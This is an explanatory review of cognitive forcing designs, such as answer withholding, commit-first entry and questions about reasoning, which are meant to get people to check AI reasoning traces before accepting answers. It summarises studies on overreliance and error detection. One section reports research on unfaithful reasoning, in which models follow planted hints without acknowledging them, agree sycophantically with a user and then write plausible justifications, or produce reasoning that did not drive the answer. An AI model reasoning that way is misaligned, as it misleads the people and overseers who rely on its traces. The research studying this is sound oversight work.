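# Cognitive forcing designs for reviewing AI reasoning before accepting its answer

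## What cognitive forcing designs are and how their effects are measured

A cognitive forcing design is an interface feature that makes a person think, at the moment of decision, before accepting an AI system's answer. People who use AI tools frequently accept wrong suggestions, a problem long known in research on decision aids. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) noted in *To Trust or to Think* that adding explanations does not appear to stop people from doing this. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which gives the reader something to check. This text is called a reasoning trace, and some products replace it with a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Anyone considering adding a forcing feature to either one needs to know whether it makes people accept fewer wrong answers, how much effort it adds, how much users dislike it, and how many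 give up.

Take a shop that raises the price of a $200 coat by 20 percent and later takes 20 percent off the new price. A customer asks an AI model what the coat costs now. The trace has three steps:

1. Twenty percent of $200 is $40, so the price rises to $240.
2. The 20 percent discount removes the same $40.
3. $240 minus $40 is $200.

The model's answer of $200 is wrong because of a mistake in step 2. The discount applies to $240 and comes to $48, so the coat costs $192. A reader who stops at step 2 can find the mistake in a few seconds, but one in a hurry may well have guessed $200 already.

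### One wrong answer in five interfaces

In an ordinary chat interface, the customer types the question and sees the answer, $200. Clicking a line above the answer may show the reasoning, but the customer can read the figure and go to the shop without opening it.

**Answer withholding** shows the reasoning but hides the final answer until the user acts. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, built a version for logic problems. A progress bar runs while the model generates its trace, then the full trace appears, followed by a "Final Answer" button. Participants either press the button or solve the problem without it. The researchers wanted participants to form a tentative answer before seeing the model's. In the coat example, the customer would reach step 2 without having seen a verdict. But step 3 contains the answer, so showing the full trace reveals what the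 button is meant to hide. A designer has to cut the last lines or accept that some readers will skip straight to them.

A **commit-first design** asks the user to record an answer or prediction before seeing the AI's. The customer first sees only the question and types a figure. The model's answer and steps then appear, and the customer may revise the figure. A customer who typed $192 sees that the model disagrees, and comparing the two calculations leads directly to step 2. If the customer typed $200, the model agrees, which leaves less reason than before to read the steps.

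**On-demand display** hides advice or reasoning steps until the user asks to see them. If it hides the advice, the customer sees the question and a button, and can work out the price without pressing it. If it hides only the steps, the customer sees $200 at once, with a button that opens the reasoning. This second form is hard to tell apart from the ordinary chat window, and it doesn't force the customer to do anything. Even when the advice itself is hidden, Buçinca and colleagues expected only "a light form" of forcing.

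The remaining design asks the user **questions about the reasoning**. The customer sees the answer and the steps but must reply to a question before moving on. A useful question here would be "Step 2 takes 20 percent of which price?" The correct reply is $240, and a customer who gives it needs only one multiplication to get $48. A customer can answer a question such as "Have you read the steps?" with one click, without reading them. Useful questions are hard to write because the writer must either already suspect step 2 or ask about every step in the trace.

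### From the emergency department to the interface

The term comes from medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that clinicians could learn strategies to interrupt them. He described universal, generic and specific levels of strategy, with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls in clinical reasoning. A diagnostic time-out is one such interruption. In an example from the review *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a patient's asthma treatment has not helped, and the doctor should stop and ask whether the patient has asthma before asking which drug to add.

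Ten years after the first paper, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gave a longer list, including checklists, a rule to exclude the worst-case diagnosis first, and "consider the opposite", which means looking for evidence against one's first impression. The degree of force varies widely, from removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so that nobody there can give one by mistake, to merely encouraging the desired response. Under a separate heading, the paper describes a habit very close to commit-first, in which some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves.

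In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI interfaces that showed the AI's advice only when the user clicked a button, after the user had made a first decision, or after a 30-second wait. Clinicians have to remember a forcing strategy and apply it deliberately, whereas software can impose the step on users who have never heard of it. The material to be checked also changed. The explanations in the 2021 study were short lists of figures about food, while a reasoning model can produce pages of prose, so results from that kind of experiment may not apply to reasoning traces. Both the clinical and AI versions act while the person is deciding, unlike training courses that aim to improve later decisions.

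### How chat products display reasoning in late 2026

The ordinary chat window in the coat example is close to what the large products offer. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, a help page written for the Claude 4 models, describes an expandable "Thinking" section above the response in the Claude app. Clicking it opens a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw trace, and that one model does the reasoning and another summarizes it. On the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, software built on Claude receives no reasoning text unless the developer requests the summary.

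ChatGPT similarly shows its reasoning in a drop-down that users can choose to expand, according to Fernandes and colleagues. OpenAI states in its developer guide that the raw reasoning is not visible through its API, but developers can request a summary. The summary setting can be auto, concise or detailed, according to the company's reference page as quoted in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. ChatGPT users can also adjust how much the model thinks with a slider, as OpenAI explains in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, but the slider doesn't change how the reasoning is displayed.

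According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 has been able since October 7 to start answering while it is still thinking, and to add further findings later. This makes answer withholding harder to implement. When the model finished reasoning before it answered, a designer could put a button between the two steps. When the steps are interleaved, the software would have to hold back every early piece of the answer, and users would lose the benefit of seeing those pieces sooner.

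Full traces are still available from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fernandes and colleagues used one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for their withholding condition because GPT-5 provided only summaries. A company building the same interface on Claude or OpenAI's hosted models has to work with summaries.

That restriction matters because a summary can lose the step the reader needs. "Raised the price by 20 percent, then applied the discount to reach $200" is a fair summary of the coat trace, and it contains no visible mistake. A separate worry is faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues cite research in which it does not. A careful reader may approve every line of an unfaithful trace and still accept an answer that is wrong for a reason the trace omits.

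### Counting good and bad acceptances

Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Discrimination is how well a user accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, as distinct from how often the user accepts answers overall. Its simplest measure is the share of right answers the user accepts minus the share of wrong answers the user accepts.

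The counts below are invented. They describe a user who judges 100 AI answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, with an ordinary interface and with two forcing designs.

| | Ordinary interface | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 64 | 76 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Overreliance | 80% | 65% | 65% |
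| Underreliance | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Discrimination | 15 points | 15 points | 30 points |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 80 | 71 | 83 |

Both designs cut overreliance from 80 to 65 percent, so they would look equally effective in a study that reported only that figure. Design A might be a stern warning above every answer. It makes the user more suspicious of every answer, so the user rejects 12 more right answers along with 3 more wrong ones and makes 9 fewer correct decisions overall. Design B might be a question about a doubtful step in the AI's reasoning. The user catches the same 3 extra errors without rejecting any more right answers.

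Signal detection theory offers a finer measure called d′, which converts each acceptance rate into a score on the normal curve before subtracting. The ordinary interface scores 0.80, Design A 0.46 and Design B 1.26, so Design A appears to make reviewers slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Neither measure is enough to decide whether to adopt it, because that also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a wrong acceptance could kill a patient and a needless rejection meant only a minute's rechecking, a hospital might sensibly choose Design A, although its reviewers would do more work and their judgement would not improve.

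How bad Design A looks also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Call that share *e*. If a design lowers overreliance by *a* and raises underreliance by *b*, the share of correct decisions changes by

*e* × *a* − (1 − *e*) × *b*.

For Design A, *a* and *b* are both 0.15. If 20 percent of answers are wrong, the result is 0.03 − 0.12, a loss of nine percentage points. If half are wrong, the result is zero.

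This arithmetic matters because researchers choose *e*. Errors by a good model may be too rare to study in a short session, so many experiments use planted errors, which researchers put into AI output to see who finds them. Buçinca and colleagues simulated an AI that was right 75 percent of the time and designed each of its mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues instead selected problems that the models got wrong unaided, and the models scored five out of ten on the final set. At that error rate, a design that only made people warier could appear harmless. In daily use, where the model is right far more often, the same design would mostly lead users to reject correct answers.

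Two other factors complicate overreliance figures. First, agreement with a wrong answer does not prove that the AI caused it, since many people would say $200 on their own. Buçinca and colleagues therefore gave the same questions to participants without AI help to measure how often people make mistakes unaided. Second, a person can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one, such as $196. The table counts that as a correct rejection, though the customer still has the wrong price. The 2021 study kept such cases separate from both overreliance and correct answers, but later studies that report only final accuracy can blur the distinction.

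The downsides of forcing are harder to measure than errors. Researchers mostly ask people to rate difficulty, trust, or willingness to use the system often, and paid participants may finish an annoying task that customers would abandon. Averages can also hide differences between people, so some studies record need for cognition, a personality measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items, because a feature that demands effort might mainly help people who already enjoy such effort.

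## Why forcing engagement might reduce overreliance, and when it should not

Researchers disagree about why people accept wrong AI answers without checking them. The four recurring explanations are dual-process theory, a cost-benefit account, anchoring and processing fluency. This matters to designers because a feature that removes one cause may leave another untouched or make it worse.

### Four explanations and what they predict

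Dual-process theory holds that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic (System 1) and the other slow and deliberate (System 2). A user who has seen an AI get several answers right adopts a general rule, such as "it's usually right", and applies it without examining the case at hand. Adding an explanation changes little, because the user applies the same rule to explained answers. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warned researchers not to assume that people engage with explanations by default. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes its forcing features as attempts to move users from System 1 to System 2. If the theory is right, almost any interruption should help, even a wait that adds no new information.

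The cost-benefit account treats overreliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right, often without noticing that they do so. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, wrote the choice as a formula. A rational user accepts the AI's answer when

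*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(user) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

Here *P*(AI) is the chance that the AI is right and *P*(user) is the chance that the user would be right alone. The effort of working alone is *λ*, the reward for a right answer is *γ*, and the penalty for a wrong one is *β*. Suppose the customer with the $200 coat would get the price right 95 percent of the time with pencil and paper, the AI gets it right 85 percent of the time, and the effort of the calculation is equivalent to $2. If being right rather than wrong is worth $8, the threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the customer accepts it even though the AI is less accurate. If being right is worth $100, the threshold rises to 0.93 and the customer does the calculation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing features work by making it take more effort to rely on the AI. If so, we would expect users to do the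 least work that the interface accepts.

Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgement. A customer who has read "$200" starts from that figure and may look for reasons why it could be right. Because anchoring depends on which answer comes first, a design should help if the user forms a view before the AI's answer appears. But users can also anchor on their own answers. A customer who has typed $180 may stick to it when the model correctly gives $192.

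Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, and they can mistake that ease for understanding. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier psychological research where fluent explanations made people feel they understood more when they did not. In their study, participants overestimated their scores most after seeing the full trace. If fluency is the main problem, then making people read more well-written prose could increase their confidence in a wrong answer, and asking them to produce something would be safer because they may discover that they can't.

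Not all of these researchers had reasoning traces in mind, so the predictions below are partly inference.

| Design | Dual-process theory | Cost-benefit account | Anchoring | Processing fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer withholding | Helps, because the user has to stop | Helps little, because one click reveals the answer | Helps if the trace does not give the answer away | May harm |
| Commit-first | Helps | Helps if the user makes a real attempt | Helps, but users may cling to their own errors | Helps |
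| On-demand advice | Helps a little | Helps when the task is easy to do alone | Helps until the user asks | Little effect |
| On-demand steps | Little effect | Helps when stakes are high enough to open them | Little effect, because the answer is already visible | May harm those who open them |
| Questions about the reasoning | Helps | Helps if replying takes the same work as checking | Little effect, because the answer is already visible | Helps if users can't copy the reply from the text |

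The explanations for overreliance disagree most about whether to withhold the AI's answer. A designer who thinks anchoring is the cause would hide the answer and show the reasoning trace, but if the cause is fluency, the trace itself would be expected to increase overreliance. Commit-first designs, in which people enter their own answer first, are supported by the most explanations, though the cost-benefit account suggests a weakness, since people can type any number to get past the box.

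The explanations are also compatible. A person may follow a general rule by default and abandon it when enough money is at stake. The cost-benefit account adds the prediction that overreliance should change with the effort of checking and the reward for being right. Experimenters can test this without any forcing feature.

### Changing the price of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested that prediction in five online studies with 731 participants. Each participant had to find the one real exit among four in a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. People working alone in pilot tests scored 83.5 percent, so neither people nor the AI were clearly more accurate. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so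 anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

The first study, with 340 people, used mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. Without a path, people overrelied more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. In the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance by a model coefficient of 1.74 (95 percent interval 0.89 to 2.76). If that is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the path. The pattern fits the account, since solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking a path through it, while checking a path through a large maze takes much less work than solving it.

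In the second study, the researchers gave some participants written directions such as "left, up, right" instead of the highlighted path. Overreliance was 1.63 higher with the directions than with the path in both the medium and the large mazes, and about the same as with no explanation. This is discouraging for reasoning traces, which are much more like the directions than the path. The mistake is on the screen, but the reader has to work through the text to find it.

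The researchers then tried to make the AI's errors impossible to miss. In one version for the largest mazes, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small and the study exploratory, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an error once they notice it. Designers can't simply copy this for reasoning traces, because the software would have to find the faulty step before it could highlight it.

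Higher rewards also reduced overreliance. In the fourth study, 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and their overreliance was 0.93 lower at the higher rate (interval 0.41 to 1.46). The last study measured how much pay 76 people would give up for explanations. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for less, and the software adjusted the lower payment after each choice. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

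These studies provide good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance. They are less informative about forcing, because none included a forcing feature. The explanations were also unusually helpful, since they exposed every error. The same team earlier tested questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped two studies early because the effects did not appear to be large. The team suspects that its longer passages were too easy, as many participants skimmed for keywords. These results don't rule out an effect for prose, but the strongest evidence for the account still comes from tasks with pictures of mazes.

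Holstein and colleagues found that paying people a bonus for working without AI greatly reduced their reliance on it but changed their accuracy by only about one percentage point. Their 180 participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images, and could accept the AI's label or work alone on each one. With an ordinary payment per correct answer, participants accepted the label without trying 50.5 percent of the time. A bonus for every correct answer they reached alone cut this to 13.0 percent, but accuracy fell from 64.3 to 63.2 percent. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI had low confidence, acceptance was 19.9 percent and accuracy was 65.3 percent.

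Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to work alone and then entering the AI's label, as several admitted. Labels entered by participants who chose to work alone matched the AI's at a rate of 45.4 percent with the blanket bonus and 17.3 percent without one, although some matches were presumably honest agreement. Designers of commit-first interfaces should expect similar behavior from users who see the answer box as an obstacle.

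### When the reader has nothing to check against

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied decisions that are hard because several answers look plausible, unlike a large maze, which takes time but has one clear solution. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, with an AI's guess displayed above the text. About half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against the guess. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without the AI. To study overreliance, they used 14 biographies that the AI got wrong and for which most volunteers in a pilot had not made the same mistake.

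Participants agreed with the AI's wrong guesses more often on harder biographies. The highlights reduced this agreement on easy biographies, but the benefit faded as difficulty rose and may have reversed on the hardest ones. The evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The interaction between highlights and difficulty was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). When the researchers measured the increase in agreement over the level without AI, highlights made no significant difference at any level of difficulty.

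Explanations helped with hard mazes and easy biographies, and these results are compatible because the two kinds of explanation differ in what readers need to check them. Readers can see that a path is wrong if it crosses a wall, even if they couldn't have solved the maze themselves. A highlighted word such as "patients" doesn't settle whether somebody is a surgeon or a physician, so readers with no view of their own have nothing to compare the guess with. Reasoning traces contain both kinds of material. Anyone who can multiply can check step 2 of the coat calculation, but most readers can't check a step asserting that two drugs are safe together.

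### When forcing raises accuracy

The trade-off between overreliance and underreliance also affects how many final answers are right. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. The user ends up with the correct final answer at rate *r* when the AI is right and at rate *q* when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Forcing is meant to raise *q*. It can also lower *r*, because some users will talk themselves out of right answers. If *q* rises by Δ*q* and *r* falls by Δ*r*, accuracy improves only when

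(1 − *p*) × Δ*q* > *p* × Δ*r*.

The gain has to be more than *p* / (1 − *p*) times the loss. This test is stricter than counting rejected errors, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not increase *q*.

When the AI is right 75 percent of the time, as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the gain in *q* must be more than 3 times the loss in *r* for forcing to improve accuracy. At 95 percent, it must be more than 19 times the loss. If a forcing feature makes users change 2 more of every 100 right answers to wrong ones, it must also get them to correct 6 more of every 100 wrong answers from the weaker AI, or 38 more from the stronger one, just to keep accuracy the same. If users already correct a fifth of the stronger AI's errors, *q* can rise by at most 80 points, so even a feature that led users to correct every error would lower accuracy if it reduced *r* by more than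 4.2 points.

If missing an AI error does *k* times as much harm as changing a right answer to a wrong one, the required ratio falls to *p* / ((1 − *p*)*k*). For an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, *k* = 10 lowers the ratio from 19 to 1.9.

Time counts against forcing on every decision, including all those on which the AI was right. If a correct answer is worth *V* and the extra step costs *c*, and both kinds of error do equal harm, forcing pays when

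*V* × [(1 − *p*)Δ*q* − *p*Δ*r*] > *c*.

If a good feature raises *q* by 30 points, lowers *r* by only 1 point and takes 30 seconds per decision, it yields 6.75 more correct answers per 100 decisions with an AI that is right 75 percent of the time. Each extra correct answer takes about seven and a half minutes of user time. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the feature yields 0.55 more correct answers per 100 decisions, and each takes about an hour and a half. That much time may be justified for getting a drug dose right, but hardly for getting the price of a coat right.

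The arithmetic is better when people are forced to think only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI that is right 95 percent of the time can mark a tenth of its answers as doubtful, and is right on 60 percent of those. The required ratio is then 1.5 among the marked answers, and users can handle the rest at normal speed. The selective bonus that Holstein and colleagues offered worked on this principle and did better than the blanket one, but acceptance of the AI's label still fell from 73.4 to 52.3 percent on images where the AI outperformed people. The approach also requires confidence scores accurate enough to pick out the doubtful cases.

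### Readers who cannot judge a step

The case for forcing engagement assumes that effort helps workers detect errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers for whom it may not. In the model, the benefit of checking is the AI's error rate, times the chance that the worker's effort exposes an error, times what the worker gains by redoing the task. The effort of checking is then subtracted. The gain from redoing the task depends on whether the worker can do it properly.

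A forcing feature can increase effort, but it doesn't make the worker better at recognising errors. If an hour of study would barely improve someone's chance of spotting the flaw, it is sensible for them not to look. Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in ability can separate a worker who checks from one who accepts everything. Checking is also harder to justify when the AI is better. By their formula, if the error rate falls from 35 percent to 5 percent and nothing else changes, a worker needs seven times the detection ability before any checking is worth the effort.

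Under the model, an employer might also have reason to impose a forcing feature that workers would rather skip. Checking takes effort from workers, while the employer may bear most of the loss from an error, so workers may check less than the employer would like. Making the check compulsory could narrow that gap, but only for workers who are able to detect errors.

When readers can't assess the AI's reasoning steps, withholding the answer only gives them more time with those steps, and asking them to commit to their own answer first only produces a guess. A question about the reasoning is more likely to help if it concerns something the reader knows. For example, a patient can't tell whether 5 milligrams per kilogram is the right dose of a drug, but can easily say whether the AI used the right body weight.

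### Sound-looking reasoning with another cause

An unfaithful trace can mislead even a capable reader. Researchers test for unfaithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Among cases where the model switches to the hinted option, they count how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Young also cites earlier results for two 2025 models, 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

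Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a lease clause is enforceable and says they think it isn't. The model may agree because the tenant said so, then write a plausible legal argument. The tenant could check every step, find no error, and end up more confident than before. Seeing less of the model's text could make this worse. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 percent of their answer text. A summary of the reasoning could also leave out the acknowledgement.

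These percentages are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave faithfulness rates spread over 12.9 percentage points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so these tests may overstate the problem. But even if such a trace is faithful, a reader deciding whether to accept the answer doesn't learn from it that the hint changed the result.

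In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B and could often read the final answer from a model's internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. On difficult science questions, more of the reasoning was genuine. Users who must read the reasoning for an easy question may therefore spend much of their time on text that did not influence the answer.

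An unfaithful trace can still contain a valid argument. If every step of the coat calculation is correct and nothing is missing, the price is right even if the model reached it another way. Faithfulness matters most when the steps support an answer without proving it, as in the tenant's case. Forced reading offers the least protection in such cases.

It is also hard to know which steps deserve a reader's attention. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen models 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often they reached the original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps raised almost the same doubt about an earlier error. One had no effect, while the other exposed a misplaced point and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges that saw only the text were poor at identifying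 the steps that mattered. With training, they did reasonably well on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but still poorly on correct ones. Human readers may do better or worse, but anyone writing questions about a trace has the same problem when choosing which steps to ask about.

Du and colleagues found that in wrong responses from the smallest model, the step that most often changed the outcome was the one stating the final answer. Some of these errors seem to have first appeared in that step, after reasoning that had not been leading to them. After checking every step and pressing a "Final Answer" button, a user should therefore also check that the answer follows from the steps.

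## Experiments on whether readers find errors in AI reasoning

Making people read an AI's reasoning reduces overreliance only if they notice its errors. Several recent experiments tested whether people do, by giving participants reasoning with planted errors or answers the researchers knew to be wrong. None compared forced reading with ordinary reading. Participants knew their task was to judge the AI's work, so the results are closer to the best that forcing could achieve than to what happens in daily use.

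### Contradictions are easier to notice than gaps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, recruited 800 online workers and gave each a single moral question. Each participant saw an image, a short description of a situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched human annotators' consensus and half went against it.

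The researchers began with reasoning by GPT-4V that two annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it clean and planted one of three errors in the rest:

- For an **omission**, they removed a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a **contradiction**, they rewrote a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one.
- For a **hallucination**, they added a plausible detail that neither the image nor the text supported.

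In the coat example, going from $240 to $200 without explaining the discount would be an omission. Giving the raised price as $240 and later as $220 would be a contradiction, and adding a loyalty card that the customer never mentioned would be a hallucination.

Participants then answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?"

| Reasoning shown | Participants reporting an error | 95% interval | Difference from clean reasoning |
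|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 9.6–19.8% | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 32.6–46.6% | 23.9 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 62.6–75.4% | 53.5 points |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 59.5–72.6% | 50.8 points |

The last column matters because some people report an error whatever they read. Participants' d′ scores were about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for hallucinations and 0.75 for omissions. Even these scores may be too high, because participants who answered yes did not have to identify the error and may have objected to something else.

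Omissions are probably hard to notice because the reader has to know what should be there, and may supply the missing step without realizing it. Park and colleagues also suggest that some participants thought the missing step was too obvious to state, in which case they were not really making a mistake. The result is still worrying because omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

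Participants who missed an error rated their agreement with the verdict at 4.08 on average on a seven-point scale, close to the 4.21 average for clean reasoning. Those who reported an error averaged 3.30.

### The verdict and the tone affect how many errors people report

Four percent of participants reported an error in clean reasoning when the verdict matched the annotators' consensus, compared with 27 percent when it went against the consensus. Reports also rose for flawed reasoning, from 31 to 48 percent for omissions and from 55 to 82 percent for contradictions. Many participants seem to have concluded that the reasoning was faulty because they disliked the verdict.

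Verdicts that went against the consensus made readers more suspicious, but not clearly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The gap between reasoning with contradictions and reasoning without errors was 51 points when the verdict matched the consensus and 55 points when it didn't. For omissions, the gap shrank from 27 to 21 points. Some of the apparent false alarms may be reasonable, since moral questions have no agreed answer and a reader who thinks a verdict is wrong can infer that the argument for it contains an error.

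This pattern weakens the case for forced reading, because the readers who over-rely on the AI are those content with a wrong answer, and they are the least inclined to report a problem. It also supports hiding the answer until readers have gone through the steps, but Park and colleagues always displayed it, so they did not test this.

The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by changing a few words, using "might" or "perhaps" in hedged versions, for example, and "definitely" or "without doubt" in confident ones. Participants reported errors 50.4 percent of the time with hedged wording, 47.0 percent with neutral wording and 40.5 percent with confident wording. In the statistical model, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording.

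It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. All three percentages are below 58 percent, the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning, so they must include sound reasoning as well. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the effect appeared to be largest for omissions.

Tone made no clear difference to how much participants said they trusted the system. But in *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), a fact-checking study with 68 participants, Sun, Wei and colleagues found that expressions of certainty increased trust. Either result would be a reason to remove words like "definitely" from a trace before displaying it, which takes no effort from the user.

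### Asking about errors is already a prompt

Park and colleagues describe their yes-or-no question as a measure of the casual scrutiny people give explanations in ordinary use. But people using an ordinary chat window aren't asked whether the reasoning contains an error. Being asked alerts people that there may be one, so the question works much like a simple forcing feature.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) gives some idea of what people do without such a question. Violations were planted in ordinary AI replies, not reasoning traces, and participants could request changes. They named the violation in their requests for 38 percent of the faulty replies, or 30 percent when the AI had first asked them clarifying questions, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants said they had noticed the violation in 50 and 40 percent of cases, respectively. Some people apparently notice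 a problem without mentioning it, although it is also easy to claim afterwards to have noticed. The materials differ too much from the moral questions for a direct comparison, but a detection rate of almost 70 percent is probably too high to expect of people who are simply reading an answer.

### Knowing that something is wrong, but not where

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 university students to pick out the faulty step in AI solutions, because a reader who suspects an error but can't find it has to redo the whole problem or guess. GPT-5 had correctly solved each of the arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats, and the researchers planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the solutions. Participants could choose a step, "No error" or "I cannot determine".

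| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Faulty step found | Correct traces flagged | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| A series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| A reusable template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
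| A direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |

Across all rows combined, participants flagged 94 percent of the flawed traces but found the faulty step in only 63 percent. They also flagged 14 percent of the correct traces. Lim and colleagues report higher rates for finding the step, ranging from 52.2 percent with the template to 95.5 percent with plain reasoning, because they exclude participants who didn't name one. Of the 109 participants who found the right step, only 43 chose the type of error the researchers had planted, although some of the categories were easy to confuse.

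The 94 percent is much higher than anything Park and colleagues found, and there are good reasons not to expect it elsewhere. The problems had definite answers, and "I cannot determine" counted as flagging an error. More importantly, each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some flawed and some correct, so anyone who noticed that two versions disagreed knew one was wrong. Users of a chat product can't make that comparison because they see only one version.

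Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. The format with a plan won the most votes for overall usefulness, but its readers found the faulty step only half the time. The series of subproblems won the most votes for encouraging critical evaluation, 16 out of 50, but had the highest false alarm rate, 20.8 percent compared with 7.7 percent for plain reasoning. That gap is a difference of only three answers, so it could easily be chance. The gap in finding the faulty step, 21 of 24 against 12 of 24, is more convincing. A company that chose its reasoning display by asking users which they liked could end up with one that makes errors harder to find.

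Structure can also help readers find errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed only the presentation of each solution. Their 125 participants checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. They detected 73.5 percent of errors with ordinary text, 80.6 percent when the interface revealed one step at a time and gave matching numbers the same color, and 85.6 percent when it drew the steps as a diagram. Participants were also faster with the diagram, taking 57.9 seconds per problem compared with 64.7 for text. In the study by Lim and colleagues, by contrast, a different prompt produced each format, so the wording and amount of detail also changed.

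Showing one step at a time is a mild form of forced reading. Readers took less time with this design, but the color coding could account for some or all of the gain. The study also drew its solutions from a pool of 450 flawed and 50 correct ones, so it is better suited to measuring missed errors than false alarms.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Finding errors is harder when readers can't solve the problem themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates, who could follow a science explanation but mostly couldn't solve problems from India's elite engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight problems, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

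The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Three groups also saw one kind of explanation each: the full trace from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, or an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards. The last group saw arguments for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
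|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

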